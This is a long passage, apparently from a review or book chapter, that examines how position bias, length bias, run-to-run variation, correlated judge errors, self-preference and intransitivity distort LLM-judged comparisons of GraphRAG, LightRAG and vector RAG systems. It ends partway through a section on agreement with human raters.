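Zeng and colleagues had LightRAG answer the same questions twice and asked GPT-4o-mini to compare the two sets of answers in the usual way. GPT-4o-mini preferred one set by 90% to 10%, when the result should have been about even. Gemini Flash, Qwen2.5-Max, DeepSeek V3.1 and Llama 4 made the same mistake.

The winning answers came first in the prompt and were longer, and the judge went through the questions only once, so the 90% combines several effects. In a separate test of order, the answers that came first tended to win, and the two win rates could differ by more than 30 percentage points.

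One set was longer, which is odd because two runs of the same system should produce answers of about the same average length. Zeng and colleagues may have put the longer answer from each pair into the same set, but they do not say so. The experiment shows how badly the method can fail, but it is a poor guide to the size of the error in a typical published comparison.

### What happens when the answers swap places

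Suppose that system A's answer is better on 40% of questions and system B's is better on 20%. On the remaining 40%, the judge sees no clear difference and picks whichever answer comes first. The same judge and the same answers can then produce very different results:

| Method | A wins | Ties | B wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| A always comes first | 80% | 0% | 20% |
| A always comes second | 40% | 0% | 60% |
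| Average of both orders | 60% | 0% | 40% |
| Both orders, with inconsistent verdicts counted as ties | 40% | 40% | 20% |

With a fixed order, either system can win, depending on which order is used. Judging both orders gives the right winner, and the last two rows agree if each tie counts as half a win. Only the last row shows that the judge's preference was stable on just 60% of the questions.

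More generally, let $a$ be the share of questions that A wins in both orders, and $r$ the share on which the judge picks the first answer. A's win rates are

$$W_{\text{first}} = a + r, \qquad W_{\text{second}} = a, \qquad \bar W = a + \frac{r}{2},$$

where $\bar W$ is the average. The difference between the first two is $r$. Real judges are less tidy than this, but if there are no ties, the verdict must have changed on at least that share of the questions.

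For *RAG vs. GraphRAG*, Han, Ma and colleagues showed judges each pair of summaries in both orders, using meetings (QMSum) and stories (ODSum-story). The judges compared vector RAG with GraphRAG's local search and with its global search. The table shows GraphRAG's win rate (%) when its summary came first and when it came second.

| GraphRAG search, collection and criterion | GPT-4o, first / second | GPT-5.4, first / second |
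|---|---|---|
| Local, meetings, comprehensiveness | 97 / 12 | 44 / 12 |
| Local, meetings, diversity | 91 / 82 | 62 / 38 |
| Local, stories, comprehensiveness | 62 / 26 | 47 / 23 |
| Local, stories, diversity | 63 / 55 | 56 / 44 |
| Global, meetings, comprehensiveness | 59 / 0 | 6 / 0 |
| Global, meetings, diversity | 91 / 91 | 59 / 56 |
| Global, stories, comprehensiveness | 26 / 6 | 12 / 3 |
| Global, stories, diversity | 85 / 74 | 61 / 47 |

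(The main text of the paper and the headings of its results disagree about which order is which. The figures here follow the headings, because only that reading fits the paper's finding that GPT-4o often favours the first summary.)

In the first row, which is the most extreme, local search won 97% of GPT-4o's comparisons on comprehensiveness when it came first and 12% when it came second, so the swap changed at least 85% of the verdicts. Its win rate averaged over the two orders, about 54%, looks like a close contest. In the simple model above, local search was better on 12% of the questions, vector RAG was better on 3%, and order decided the other 85%.

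Swapping the order of the answers changed the winner in two of the eight comparisons with global search and in four of the eight with local search. On average, vector RAG led global search on comprehensiveness and global search led on diversity, and these leads mostly held in both orders. One exception was GPT-4o's comparison of comprehensiveness for the meetings, which global search won with 59% when its answer came first.

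Han and colleagues conclude that GPT-5.4 has less position bias than GPT-4o but still some. This holds for comprehensiveness, where the average difference between the two orders falls from 50 points to 18, but for diversity the difference rises from 7 points to 13. The rise may be due to chance, because the meetings test was probably small. Every win rate on it matches a whole number of wins out of 34, rounded to two decimal places. This suggests the test had about 34 questions, so one question would move a win rate by about 3 points.

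Newer judges do not always have less position bias. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot answers that people have compared in pairs. They measured how far the first answer's win rate was from 50%. The difference was 4.5 percentage points for GPT-4o, 4.7 for GPT-4o-mini and 8.3 for GPT-5.4. Across all the judges, it ranged from 0.2 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B.

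If there are no ties, this measure is half the difference between a system's win rates in the two orders. On comprehensiveness, it would therefore average about 25 points for GPT-4o and 9 for GPT-5.4 in Han and colleagues' results. GPT-5.4's figure is close to its result on MT-Bench, but GPT-4o's is more than five times its MT-Bench result. A judge's bias on chatbot answers may be a poor guide to its bias on long summaries.

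The position a model favours can also change between experiments. GPT-4o-mini favoured the first answer in Zeng and colleagues' experiments, and they suggest that language models may pay more attention to the start of a prompt. But *BayesJudge* (2026) found that the same model favoured the second summary on SummEval, a benchmark of summaries. Of the 329 comparisons in which order affected its verdict, GPT-4o-mini chose the summary shown second both times in 273 and the one shown first both times in 27. Claude Haiku 4.5 had an even stronger preference for the second summary.

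Researchers therefore cannot play safe by always putting their own system's answer second. With some judges, that would give it an advantage.

Order matters less when one system is clearly better. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) compared a stronger and a weaker model on 80 items. With both judges, the same model won all ten repeats in each order. Order has more effect when the systems are close, which fits Pan and colleagues' finding that models often picked the first answer when their instructions did not determine a winner.

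Judging each pair in both orders is now common. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026), for example, counts a win only if GPT-5.1 prefers the same answer both times, and otherwise records a tie. This rule can produce many ties. *WARP* (2026), which is about retrieving customer reviews that reflect the balance of opinion, used it with five judges, and the share of ties ranged from 46% for Claude Sonnet 4 to 86% for Llama 3.3 70B and Amazon Nova Pro.

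*WARP* treats a high share of ties as a sign of strong position bias, but random choices could also cause them. If a judge decides close comparisons at random, its verdicts in the two orders will disagree about half the time, even if it has no preference for either position. Researchers need to repeat each order several times to separate the two causes.

### A gap of 25 tokens

Swapping the order of two answers doesn't control for their length. To test the effect of length, Zeng and colleagues compared answers that LightRAG gave to the same questions in two runs, after removing the effect of order. The answers averaged about 200 tokens. When one was 25 tokens longer, roughly an extra sentence, the gap between the win rates could exceed 50 percentage points. Without ties, that means the longer answers won more than 75% of the time.

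The answers had similar core content, but an extra sentence can add a fact. The comprehensiveness criterion rewards additional detail, so some of these wins may have been correct. Zeng and colleagues also observed that adding meaningless tokens to an answer may improve its chances of winning, but they report no figures. This effect would be much better evidence of length bias, because the added tokens contain no information.

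Norman and colleagues found almost no length bias. For each of their 21 judges, they calculated the correlation on MT-Bench between the difference in the two answers' lengths and the judge's verdict. A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The highest was 0.0103, for GPT-4o-mini, which Zeng and colleagues used as their main judge.

This contrast is probably due in part to differences in the kinds of answers being compared. MT-Bench pairs answers from different chatbots, which may differ so much in quality that length has little influence. Two answers from the same RAG system are usually much closer in quality, so a small difference in length can decide the verdict. The judge's instructions may also matter. Norman and colleagues limit their finding to the one general prompt they used, and a prompt that asks which answer gives more detail is more likely to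 favour the longer one.

Neither experiment fully separates length from quality. The correlation on MT-Bench does not hold quality constant, so a real preference for length could fail to show up if the longer answers were often worse. To isolate length, researchers could write a longer version of an answer with the same facts and have the judge compare the two in both orders. For research on RAG, Zeng and colleagues' test is more relevant than MT-Bench, but its effect of more than 50 points is probably an upper estimate.

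### Repeating the comparison

A judge can also give different verdicts on the same prompt. After adjusting for order and length, Zeng and colleagues compared vector RAG with FastGraphRAG five times on the same agriculture questions. FastGraphRAG is a graph-based system that ranks retrieved text with the PageRank algorithm. It won the first and third rounds, vector RAG won the second and fourth, and the fifth was a tie.

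Two almost equal systems should produce apparently contradictory results like these, so a researcher who runs only one round could report any of the three outcomes.

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, measured how often individual verdicts change. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini each compared 29 pairs of answers 50 times. For each pair, Yagubyan calculated the flip rate, which is the share of verdicts that differ from the judge's most common one:

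$$\text{flip rate} = 1 - \frac{\max(n_A,\, n_B,\, n_{\text{tie}})}{N},$$

where $n_A$, $n_B$ and $n_{\text{tie}}$ are the numbers of wins for each answer and of ties, and $N$ is the number of trials. If A wins 40 of 50 trials, B wins 8 and 2 are ties, the flip rate is 1 − 40/50, or 20%.

The average flip rate was 13.6%, but the median was only 4% for GPT-4o-mini and 6% for GPT-4.1-mini. Most of the instability came from a minority of pairs. Each judge had a flip rate above 20% on eight of the 29, and the highest was 56%. (A rate above 50% is possible because there are three outcomes.)

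Yagubyan deliberately chose answers of similar quality, so the rates should be lower when one answer is clearly better. The answer order also varied randomly between trials, so position bias may have caused some of the changes.

Setting the temperature to 0 reduced the average flip rate to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. *Pinned and Still Unstable* also found that verdicts could change at temperature 0 when the version of the judge was fixed, as about 2.9% did for one judge. Small differences in how a provider's computers process the same request are a likely cause.

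Repeating each comparison and taking the majority verdict helps, but with diminishing returns. In Yagubyan's main experiment, a single trial matched the majority of all 50 trials 86.6% of the time. Reaching 90% took about three trials, and reaching 95% took 11. On the less stable half of the pairs, reaching 90% took 15 trials. The five repeats that Edge and colleagues used for GraphRAG are therefore considerably better than one, but not enough to settle every close comparison.

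An overall win rate is more stable than a single verdict because changes in opposite directions partly cancel out. If each of 125 verdicts had a 13.6% chance of differing from the usual one, this randomness alone would typically move the win rate by about 3 percentage points. A shift of that size could affect LightRAG's narrow leads over GraphRAG but is far too small to explain its large lead over vector RAG.

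Repetition also cannot correct a consistent bias, because running a biased judge five times with the answers in the same order would repeat the same error. Norman and colleagues found that Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave almost the same verdicts every time, with a reliability above 0.95 on a scale where 1 is perfect, yet had the strongest position bias of all the judges.

### A procedure that combines the remedies

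Zeng and colleagues designed a procedure to deal with order, length and random variation together:

1. Both systems answer each question without a length limit.
2. If the lengths differ by more than 10 words, the system with the shorter answer writes it again, this time with a target length in its prompt.
3. If several attempts fail, a model adds words to the shorter answer without changing its meaning. Zeng and colleagues discard the pair if the difference is still more than 10 words.
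4. The judge scores both answers from 0 to 5 on comprehensiveness, relevance, empowerment and directness. It does this twice in each order.
5. For each answer, the researchers average the scores over the two orders and add up the criteria. The higher total wins, and equal totals are a tie.
6. They repeat the evaluation of all the questions 25 times, then report the median win rate and the spread.

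With 150 questions per collection, this takes up to 15,000 scoring requests for each pair of systems, compared with 125 requests for a single pass through LightRAG's 125 questions.

Averaging over both orders is the least controversial part of the procedure because it treats the systems equally and leaves their answers unchanged. Length alignment changes the answers and treats the systems differently. LightRAG usually writes longer answers than vector RAG, so vector RAG is usually the system instructed to write a second, longer version. That version may be better because the model makes fuller use of the passages it retrieved. If so, length alignment has improved vector RAG's answer as well as removing LightRAG's unfair advantage in length.

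Whether this is fair depends on what the researcher wants to know. Someone choosing a system would want to compare the answers the systems actually give. Someone studying retrieval might ask which system provides better material for an answer of a given length, and alignment is more suitable for that.

The forced additions in step 3 are harder to defend, since Zeng and colleagues themselves suspect that meaningless words help an answer win. The padding could also lower the answer's score for directness. Zeng and colleagues successfully aligned 85% of pairs and discarded the rest. If the discarded pairs mostly involved a system that had found very little to write about, the procedure removed some of the clearest differences between the systems.

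The 25 rounds all use the same 150 questions, so they measure random variation between rounds but not how much the result would change with a new set of 150 questions. A narrow spread across the rounds can therefore make a win rate look more certain than it is.

When Zeng and colleagues applied the procedure to the two sets of LightRAG answers, both GPT-4o-mini and Gemini Flash rated the sets about equal. This is clearly better than a 90% to 10% split, but comparing a system with itself cannot show whether the procedure detects real differences in quality. The procedure did find some differences between the systems, but Zeng and colleagues report no test on answers with a known difference.

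### From 66.70% to 39.06%

Zeng and colleagues then used the procedure to compare LightRAG, GraphRAG, FastGraphRAG and vector RAG on the agriculture, music and mixed collections from UltraDomain. GPT-4o-mini wrote the answers and judged them. On agriculture, LightRAG's win rate against vector RAG was 39.06%, whereas Guo and colleagues had reported 66.70%. Its win rate against GraphRAG was 32.33%, whereas they had reported 56.38%.

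Some of the fall comes from how ties are counted. The original evaluation did not allow ties, but in most of the new comparisons, over 20% of the results were ties. If exactly 20% of the results against vector RAG were ties, vector RAG won 40.94% and LightRAG won 39.06%. Counting each tie as half a win would then put LightRAG at 49.06%, almost level with vector RAG, and the fall would be about 18 points instead of 28.

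Several other things changed at the same time:

| | Original LightRAG evaluation | Re-evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 125 about the collection as a whole | 150, of which 100 concern a single entity or relation |
| Criteria for the overall winner | Comprehensiveness, diversity, empowerment | Comprehensiveness, relevance, empowerment, directness |
| Verdict | Judge names a winner | Judge gives scores, and the higher total wins |
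| Ties | Not allowed | Allowed |
| Length | As written | Aligned to within 10 words |
| Order | Alternated, according to Guo and colleagues | Both orders, averaged |
| Rounds | Not reported | 25 |

The new questions probably favour vector RAG. Zeng and colleagues took entities, relations and larger groups of connected entities from a knowledge graph of each collection, and had a model write 50 questions about each type. Vector RAG did much worse on questions about the larger groups than on the other two types, which make up two thirds of the total. LightRAG and GraphRAG were originally evaluated on broad questions, so the new questions partly test a different task.

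Zeng and colleagues had good reasons to replace the old questions. When they used the earlier question-writing method on a Harry Potter novel, one of the resulting questions was which quantitative methods could predict box-office success. They also had FastGraphRAG retrieve text for 150 such questions. GPT-4o-mini rated the text's relevance from 0 to 5, and more than half of the ratings were 0 or 1. If a collection contains almost nothing relevant to a question, the judge mostly compares how well the model writes from general knowledge.

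The changes to the criteria also favoured vector RAG. Zeng and colleagues replaced diversity in LightRAG's rubric with relevance and added directness. Both new criteria reward answers that keep to the question. Dropping diversity may have mattered less, because LightRAG's overall results had followed comprehensiveness much more closely than diversity.

Another result in the paper avoids some of these problems because the same researchers ran both evaluations. When Zeng and colleagues used the existing method, LightRAG beat vector RAG by 72% to 28%. Under their new procedure, vector RAG was slightly ahead. But the two procedures differ in scoring, ties, criteria and length, and the paper does not state that both used the same questions.

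A better experiment would use one set of questions and change one feature at a time, starting with the order of the answers, then their length, then the scoring. The fall from 66.70% shows that LightRAG's lead depends heavily on how researchers run the evaluation, but without such an experiment, it is unclear how much of that lead was due to bias.

Across the three collections, FastGraphRAG did best, followed by GraphRAG, vector RAG and LightRAG. Zeng and colleagues summarised each comparison by subtracting one system's win rate from the other's, with ties included in the total. LightRAG lost to FastGraphRAG by 21 points and to GraphRAG by 11. All other differences were below 8 points.

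The graph-based systems kept one clear advantage, in comprehensiveness. All three beat vector RAG on this criterion on the music collection, the only collection with published results for each criterion, even though LightRAG lost overall. Neither order nor a large difference in length can explain this result, so it supports the original claim that graphs help systems cover a topic more fully. The margins may be small, though, because often more than half of the comparisons on individual criteria were ties.

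### Did LightRAG's answer always come first?

Position bias can explain LightRAG's original lead only if its answers were shown first more often than its rivals' answers. Zeng and colleagues write that existing studies kept the answers in a fixed order, and that the original evaluation always put LightRAG's answer before vector RAG's. But Guo and colleagues say in both versions of their paper that they alternated the order.

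Both accounts have some support. Zeng and colleagues may have thought the placement never changed because the released LightRAG script uses a fixed order, but Guo and colleagues could have run the script again with the files swapped. In the two comparisons that Guo and colleagues print in full, LightRAG's answer comes second and wins.

The win rates in the later version of the paper are all multiples of 0.4%, which also fits 125 questions judged once in each order. This doesn't confirm that the order was swapped, because judging every pair twice in the same order would give the same multiples.

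The inference does not extend directly to the 66.70% that Zeng and colleagues quote, because that figure comes from the first version of the paper, whose win rates do not fit 125 or 250 verdicts. However, the later version reports a very similar figure, 67.6%. If Guo and colleagues had used a fixed order for the first version and both orders for the second, a judge with a strong position bias would probably have changed the figure more.

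If Guo and colleagues used both orders equally, a general preference for the first answer would have cancelled out and could not explain LightRAG's lead over vector RAG. The greater length of LightRAG's answers would then be the most likely source of bias, since random variation is too small to explain the lead. They could settle the question of order by publishing each verdict with the order in which the two answers appeared.

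## Whether different judges and pairings give the same ranking

A different judge model might choose a different winner, even if researchers correct for order, length and random variation. In Han and colleagues' order tests, GPT-4o rated GraphRAG's local search slightly ahead of vector RAG on the comprehensiveness of meeting summaries, while GPT-5.4 rated it far behind. Some researchers therefore use several judges and combine their verdicts.

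### Five judges and one pooled vote

Hossain and Sarıyüce (2026), in *Core-based Hierarchies for Efficient GraphRAG*, used five judges to test a change to how GraphRAG finds communities in its graph. The original system uses an algorithm called Leiden. When most entities have only a few connections, very many divisions of the graph score almost equally well, so rerunning Leiden can produce different communities. Hossain and Sarıyüce replaced Leiden with a method that repeatedly removes the least connected entities and always gives the same result.

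The judges were DeepSeek v3.2, Qwen3 Next 80B, GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. Each compared every pair of answers three times, with the order randomised. A majority vote over the three runs decided each judge's verdict, and a second vote across the judges decided the winner.

The table compares the most consistent new variant with the version of GraphRAG that has the second most detailed summaries. Each cell gives the new variant's percentages of wins and losses, and the rest are ties.

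| Model that wrote the answers | Podcasts, comprehensiveness | Podcasts, diversity | News, comprehensiveness | News, diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 58 / 40 | 66 / 34 | 54 / 38 | 56 / 42 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50 / 48 | 49 / 46 | 44 / 40 | 44 / 46 |
| GPT-5-mini | 52 / 42 | 56 / 36 | 40 / 40 | 40 / 37 |

The new variant's advantage was clearest with GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model, and mostly small with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini. The documents also differed between models, because Hossain and Sarıyüce tried to use only texts newer than each model's training data. That left 36 podcast transcripts for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 13 for GPT-4o-mini. Too few were new enough for GPT-5-mini, so they used all 72.

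The panel favoured different systems on different criteria. With GPT-3.5 Turbo on the news articles, the new variant won on comprehensiveness and diversity but lost on empowerment (46 to 51) and directness (46 to 54).

Hossain and Sarıyüce report only the final votes, with no agreement figures by judge or criterion, so it is unclear how far the five judges agreed. A three-to-two vote counts the same as a unanimous one, so the table would look the same even if the same two judges had dissented on every question.

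Voting can also exaggerate a small preference. If every verdict independently had a 55% chance of going to system A, A's win rate would be about 64% after a vote over three runs and another over five judges. Pooled win rates are therefore not directly comparable with averages of single verdicts, such as those in the original GraphRAG paper.

A related problem is that Hossain and Sarıyüce seem to have treated all 15 verdicts on a question (five judges times three runs) as separate evidence in their significance tests. Several of the diversity comparisons split 52% to 48% without ties, with a published p-value of 0.083. A simple test gives this value for 1,875 independent verdicts, which is 15 for each of the 125 questions. With one independent verdict per question, the p-value would be about 0.65.

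They report that the most consistent variant was significantly better on comprehensiveness in all six of its main comparisons with GPT-3.5 Turbo. If each question counts once, at most two of the six are significant at the usual 0.05 level, even before correcting for multiple tests.

### Why nine judges can be worth two

Judges often make the same mistakes, so fifteen verdicts on the same pair of answers provide less evidence than fifteen independent ones would. For example, when Zeng and colleagues compared two sets of answers from the same system, all five judges preferred the same set.

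The effective sample size measures how much this matters. Suppose that $n$ judges have errors with the same variance, $\sigma^2$, and that the errors of any two judges have a correlation of $r$. The variance of the judges' average error is then

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\bigl(1+(n-1)r\bigr).$$

For $n_{\text{eff}}$ independent judges, it would be $\sigma^2/n_{\text{eff}}$. Setting the two equal gives

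$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}.$$

Nine judges count as nine independent judges if their errors are unrelated ($r = 0$) and as one judge if they always make the same errors ($r = 1$).

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this correlation for nine models from seven model families. The models read two short statements and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. For each of the 1,000 items, 100 people had already given their own labels, and Kohli counted a model's answer as an error if it differed from the most common human label. The mean correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, so

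$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{9}{1+8\times 0.391} = \frac{9}{4.128} \approx 2.18.$$

With the same correlation of 0.391, five judges are equivalent to 1.95 independent ones, so the last four together add the equivalent of less than one. Adding more judges cannot raise the effective number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, and the best single model on 71.8%. In Kohli's simulation, independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. Even unanimous verdicts were wrong 9.1% of the time.

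Judges could err together simply because some items are harder than others. To test this, Kohli shuffled each model's errors among items on which people had disagreed to a similar degree. The mean correlation between models' errors fell to 0.06, so difficulty, as measured by human disagreement, explains only a small part of it.

Choosing judges from different companies lowered the correlation only slightly. It was 0.437 between the two OpenAI models and averaged 0.389 between models from different families. The most similar pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.603.

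Kohli also tested the nine models on RewardBench, where a judge picks the better of two replies and the correct choice is known. The effective number of judges was 1.99. RewardBench is closer to the GraphRAG rubric than the previous task, which didn't compare long answers, but it doesn't cover comprehensiveness, diversity or empowerment. Kohli notes that the correlation between judges may differ for open-ended answers.

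The same figure cannot be calculated directly for Hossain and Sarıyüce's panel. The formula uses the correlation between the judges' errors, and a global question has no correct verdict against which to identify errors. Using the correlation between verdicts instead would be misleading, because good judges should agree when one answer is clearly better.

A panel can still reduce the influence of one model's peculiarities. Researchers can also give better judges more weight, and *Who can we trust?* (2026) proposes estimating each judge's reliability from the comparisons instead of assuming it. But in Kohli's main experiment, weighting the models by their accuracy raised the panel's score only from 72.0% to 72.2%, even though the weights came from the human labels. Publishing each judge's results separately would be more useful and much easier.

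### Agreement depends on the criterion

Judges may agree about one quality but not another. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026), six models answered six yes-or-no questions about each of a chatbot's replies. Some replies gave advice or made decisions in areas such as finance and hiring, and others responded to requests about violence, crime and similar harms.

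The table gives the judges' raw agreement on the English replies, followed by Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

| Criterion | Advice and decisions | Violence, crime and similar |
|---|---|---|
| Does the reply refuse? | 99.8% / 0.40 | 95.5% / 0.90 |
| Does it explain its decision? | 77.1% / 0.54 | 77.2% / 0.52 |
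| Does it give warnings? | 82.2% / 0.13 | 80.6% / 0.52 |
| Is it helpful? | 90.1% / 0.19 | 90.2% / 0.78 |
| Is it safe? | 73.8% / −0.04 | 92.0% / 0.60 |
| Is it culturally sensitive? | 85.4% / 0.19 | 53.8% / 0.03 |

When one system wins nearly every comparison, a panel's raw agreement can be high just because one verdict is so common. It therefore needs the same correction for chance as the raw agreement between the judge and the claim counts.

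Vishnubhotla and colleagues conclude that judges agree more on explicit, observable features, such as a refusal, than on qualities that need interpretation. For example, one judge sometimes took cultural sensitivity to mean mentioning cultural details and sometimes to mean avoiding stereotypes. Warnings are one exception, because the judges barely agreed about them in the advice replies even though warnings are easy to see.

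Judges will probably agree more on comprehensiveness than on empowerment. They can partly assess comprehensiveness by counting the topics an answer covers. Empowerment depends on what a reader could understand and decide after reading, and LightRAG's prompt defines it in one line. This prediction is tentative because the safety judges rated single replies and did not compare pairs.

Judges could agree closely on comprehensiveness and still be wrong. Vishnubhotla and colleagues read some of Gemini 2.5 Flash's judgments and found it better at recognising appropriate content than at noticing what was missing. Several judges could agree that the answer with more headings is more comprehensive, and all overlook the same omission.

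### When the judge also wrote the answers

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour text that it wrote itself. It is an obvious concern when a paper uses the same model to write and judge answers, as the LightRAG paper did with GPT-4o-mini. But it matters less if the model wrote both answers in the pair. Let $q_A$ and $q_B$ be the quality of the two answers, and let $b$ be the bonus that the judge gives its own writing. The difference between the scores is

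$$(q_A+b)-(q_B+b)=q_A-q_B,$$

so the bonus cancels out. If another model had written answer B, A would keep an unfair advantage of $b$.

Hossain and Sarıyüce's panel has the same protection. GPT-5-mini, one of the judges, also wrote the answers in one set of tests, but it did so for both systems.

A judge's bias toward text from its own model family may not cancel completely in comparisons between GraphRAG and vector RAG. GraphRAG's answers draw on summaries written by a model, while vector RAG's draw on the original documents. GraphRAG's answers could therefore contain more of the model's own phrasing, and a judge from the same family might favor them. Using a judge from another company would help test this.

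*Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* tests many combinations of RAG components. GPT-5.1 wrote all the answers and scored how faithful each one was to the retrieved text. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the scoring instead, the scores changed, but the ranking of the main set-ups stayed the same. Claude Opus 4.7's scores on 220 examples had a correlation of only 0.44 with GPT-5.1's.

Two judges that agree only moderately on individual answers can still produce the same ranking, because some of their differences average out and a judge that is stricter with every system leaves the order unchanged. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) cites earlier evidence that judges with quite different rates of agreement with people can rank systems almost identically. Averaging does not remove a bias that helps some systems more than others, and if both judges share that bias, such as a preference for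 long answers, changing the judge will not reveal it.

The check with a second judge is encouraging, but it covered faithfulness scores. It is weaker evidence about pairwise verdicts on comprehensiveness or diversity, where the judge has no source text to consult.

### When A beats B, B beats C and C beats A

Even one judge's verdicts may not produce a ranking. They are intransitive if the judge prefers A to B and B to C, but also C to A. This can happen even if the judge is perfectly consistent on each criterion. Suppose it ranks three systems as follows:

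| Criterion | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | A | B | C |
| Diversity | B | C | A |
| Empowerment | C | A | B |

If the overall winner is the system that wins more criteria, the overall results for three systems can form a cycle. For example, A could beat B on comprehensiveness and empowerment, B could beat C on comprehensiveness and diversity, and C could beat A on diversity and empowerment. LightRAG's prompt allows the judge to choose an overall winner in this way.

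If the three rows were three judges on a panel, each would have a clear ranking, but their majority votes would form a cycle. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) suggests that a single model's cycles may arise in a similar way, because its choices follow different but coherent orderings at different times.

*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models have intransitive preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, when they judge chatbots' replies to the same instruction. The study used four groups of three chatbots, and the models judged each pair of replies in both orders. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were intransitive on 4% to 8% of instructions, with the highest rate for three chatbots of similar quality. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, the rate was 21% to 23%, little better than the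 25% expected from choosing each winner by coin toss.

Position bias partly caused the intransitivity, but GPT-4-Turbo still produced some cycles (A over B, B over C, C over A) when none of the three preferences changed with the order of the answers. Allowing ties made intransitivity more common, although it also meant the judge didn't have to pick a winner between equally good answers.

The measurements closest to the GraphRAG task come from *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026), in which models chose the better of two long answers to a question. Cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, occurred in 4.7% of cases for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 Scout and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models gave one general preference, without separate verdicts on comprehensiveness or diversity.

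*ELSPR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a much higher figure, 67.96% for Qwen2.5-Max, but this is the share of answers involved in any inconsistency among seven answers to each question. Seven answers form 35 groups of three, so even a low rate of cycles can involve most of the answers. The paper also counts as inconsistent any case where A beats B but C ties with both, which can easily happen when C's quality lies between the other two.

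### Why one baseline is not enough

Many evaluations compare each system with the same baseline and rank the systems by win rate. If there is a cycle, the ranking depends on the baseline. In the example above, C beats A and B loses to A, so using A as the baseline gives the order C, A, B. Using B gives A, B, C, and using C gives B, C, A.

The method can fail even when there is no cycle. Suppose a judge ranks systems A and B and a baseline, V, on ten questions:

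| Number of questions | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | B | A | V |
| 2 | A | V | B |
| 1 | B | V | A |
| 1 | V | A | B |

System A beats the baseline on eight of ten questions and system B beats it on seven, so the baseline comparison ranks A higher. When the two are compared directly, B beats A on seven of the ten. B usually gives the best answer but sometimes fails badly, and the baseline comparison doesn't count its wins over A.

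Xu and colleagues tested how much the choice of baseline matters by ranking 20 chatbots 20 times, using each chatbot as the baseline once. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, the overall win rates contained no cycles (A beats B, B beats C, C beats A), because the cycles on individual instructions largely averaged out. Even so, only 20% of the chatbots kept the same rank in all 20 lists. On average, 61% had the same rank under any two baselines.

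Hossain and Sarıyüce's results contain a similar reversal between two of their other variants, on the comprehensiveness of podcast answers. Against GraphRAG with the second most detailed summaries, the first variant had a win rate of 58% and the second 50%, counting ties as half. Against GraphRAG with the most detailed summaries, the first had 46% and the second 55%. With 125 questions, chance could explain this reversal, but a reader who saw only one baseline would be fairly likely to pick the wrong variant.

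Xu and colleagues recommend comparing every pair of systems and then fitting a Bradley-Terry model. This gives each system a strength, $s$, and predicts that A beats B with probability

$$P(A \text{ beats } B)=\frac{s_A}{s_A+s_B}.$$

The ranking comes from the strengths that best fit all the results. The fitted model always produces strengths, even if the verdicts contain cycles (A beats B, B beats C, C beats A), so researchers should also check its predictions against the direct comparisons.

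Another of Hossain and Sarıyüce's tests, on Microsoft's earnings calls, shows why. For diversity, the most detailed version of one variant had a win rate of 61% against GraphRAG, and a less detailed version had 54%. If GraphRAG's strength is 1, theirs are 61/39 and 54/46, or about 1.56 and 1.17. The model therefore predicts that the more detailed version will beat the other 57% of the time. When the judges compared the two directly, it won 49% of the time.

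Comparing every pair requires more judgements than comparing each system with a single baseline, but RAG papers usually test only a few systems. Edge and colleagues ran all 15 comparisons among their six set-ups; using one set-up as the baseline would have taken five. Guo and colleagues compared LightRAG with four other systems but did not compare those four with each other, so their results are a poor basis for ranking them.

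## Agreement with human raters

Even if every judge model gave the same ranking, human readers might rank the systems differently. The most direct check is to give people the same questions, answers and definitions, and count how often they choose the same winner as the judge.

No published study appears to have measured agreement between model judges and human raters on comprehensiveness, diversity or empowerment. Edge and colleagues report no human ratings of GraphRAG's answers. The NGM-RAG paper by Chen and colleagues follows GraphRAG's evaluation protocol and also takes its verdicts from a model, GPT-4o-mini. The criteria sound like qualities that people value, but that doesn't show that people and the judge apply them in the same way.

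*Addressing accuracy and hallucination of LLMs in Alzheimer's disease research* came close to a direct test. It used 70 questions from professional researchers and defined empowerment as how well an answer helps "the researcher" to understand and judge, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave all the verdicts. Claude preferred GraphRAG's answers to those of plain GPT-4o on empowerment for every type of question. The paper suggests that community summaries may produce knowledge that people can use better, but this remains a guess because no researcher rated the answers. The judge's prompts also revealed which answer came from the graph-based system and which came from an ordinary chat model. A careful study would hide this information from human raters.

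The remaining evidence comes from related tasks, mainly chatbot replies, long answers with a reference, and research reports.

### General preference on MT-Bench

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) provided the best-known evidence that a model can stand in for human judges. MT-Bench has 80 questions, each with a follow-up, on subjects such as writing, mathematics and coding. Six chatbots answered them, and 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared the answers in pairs. GPT-4 judged each pair twice, once in each order, and the study counted the result as a tie if the two verdicts disagreed.

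The table shows how often two raters agreed about the answers to the opening questions.

| | GPT-4 and a person | Two people | Two random judges |
|---|---|---|---|
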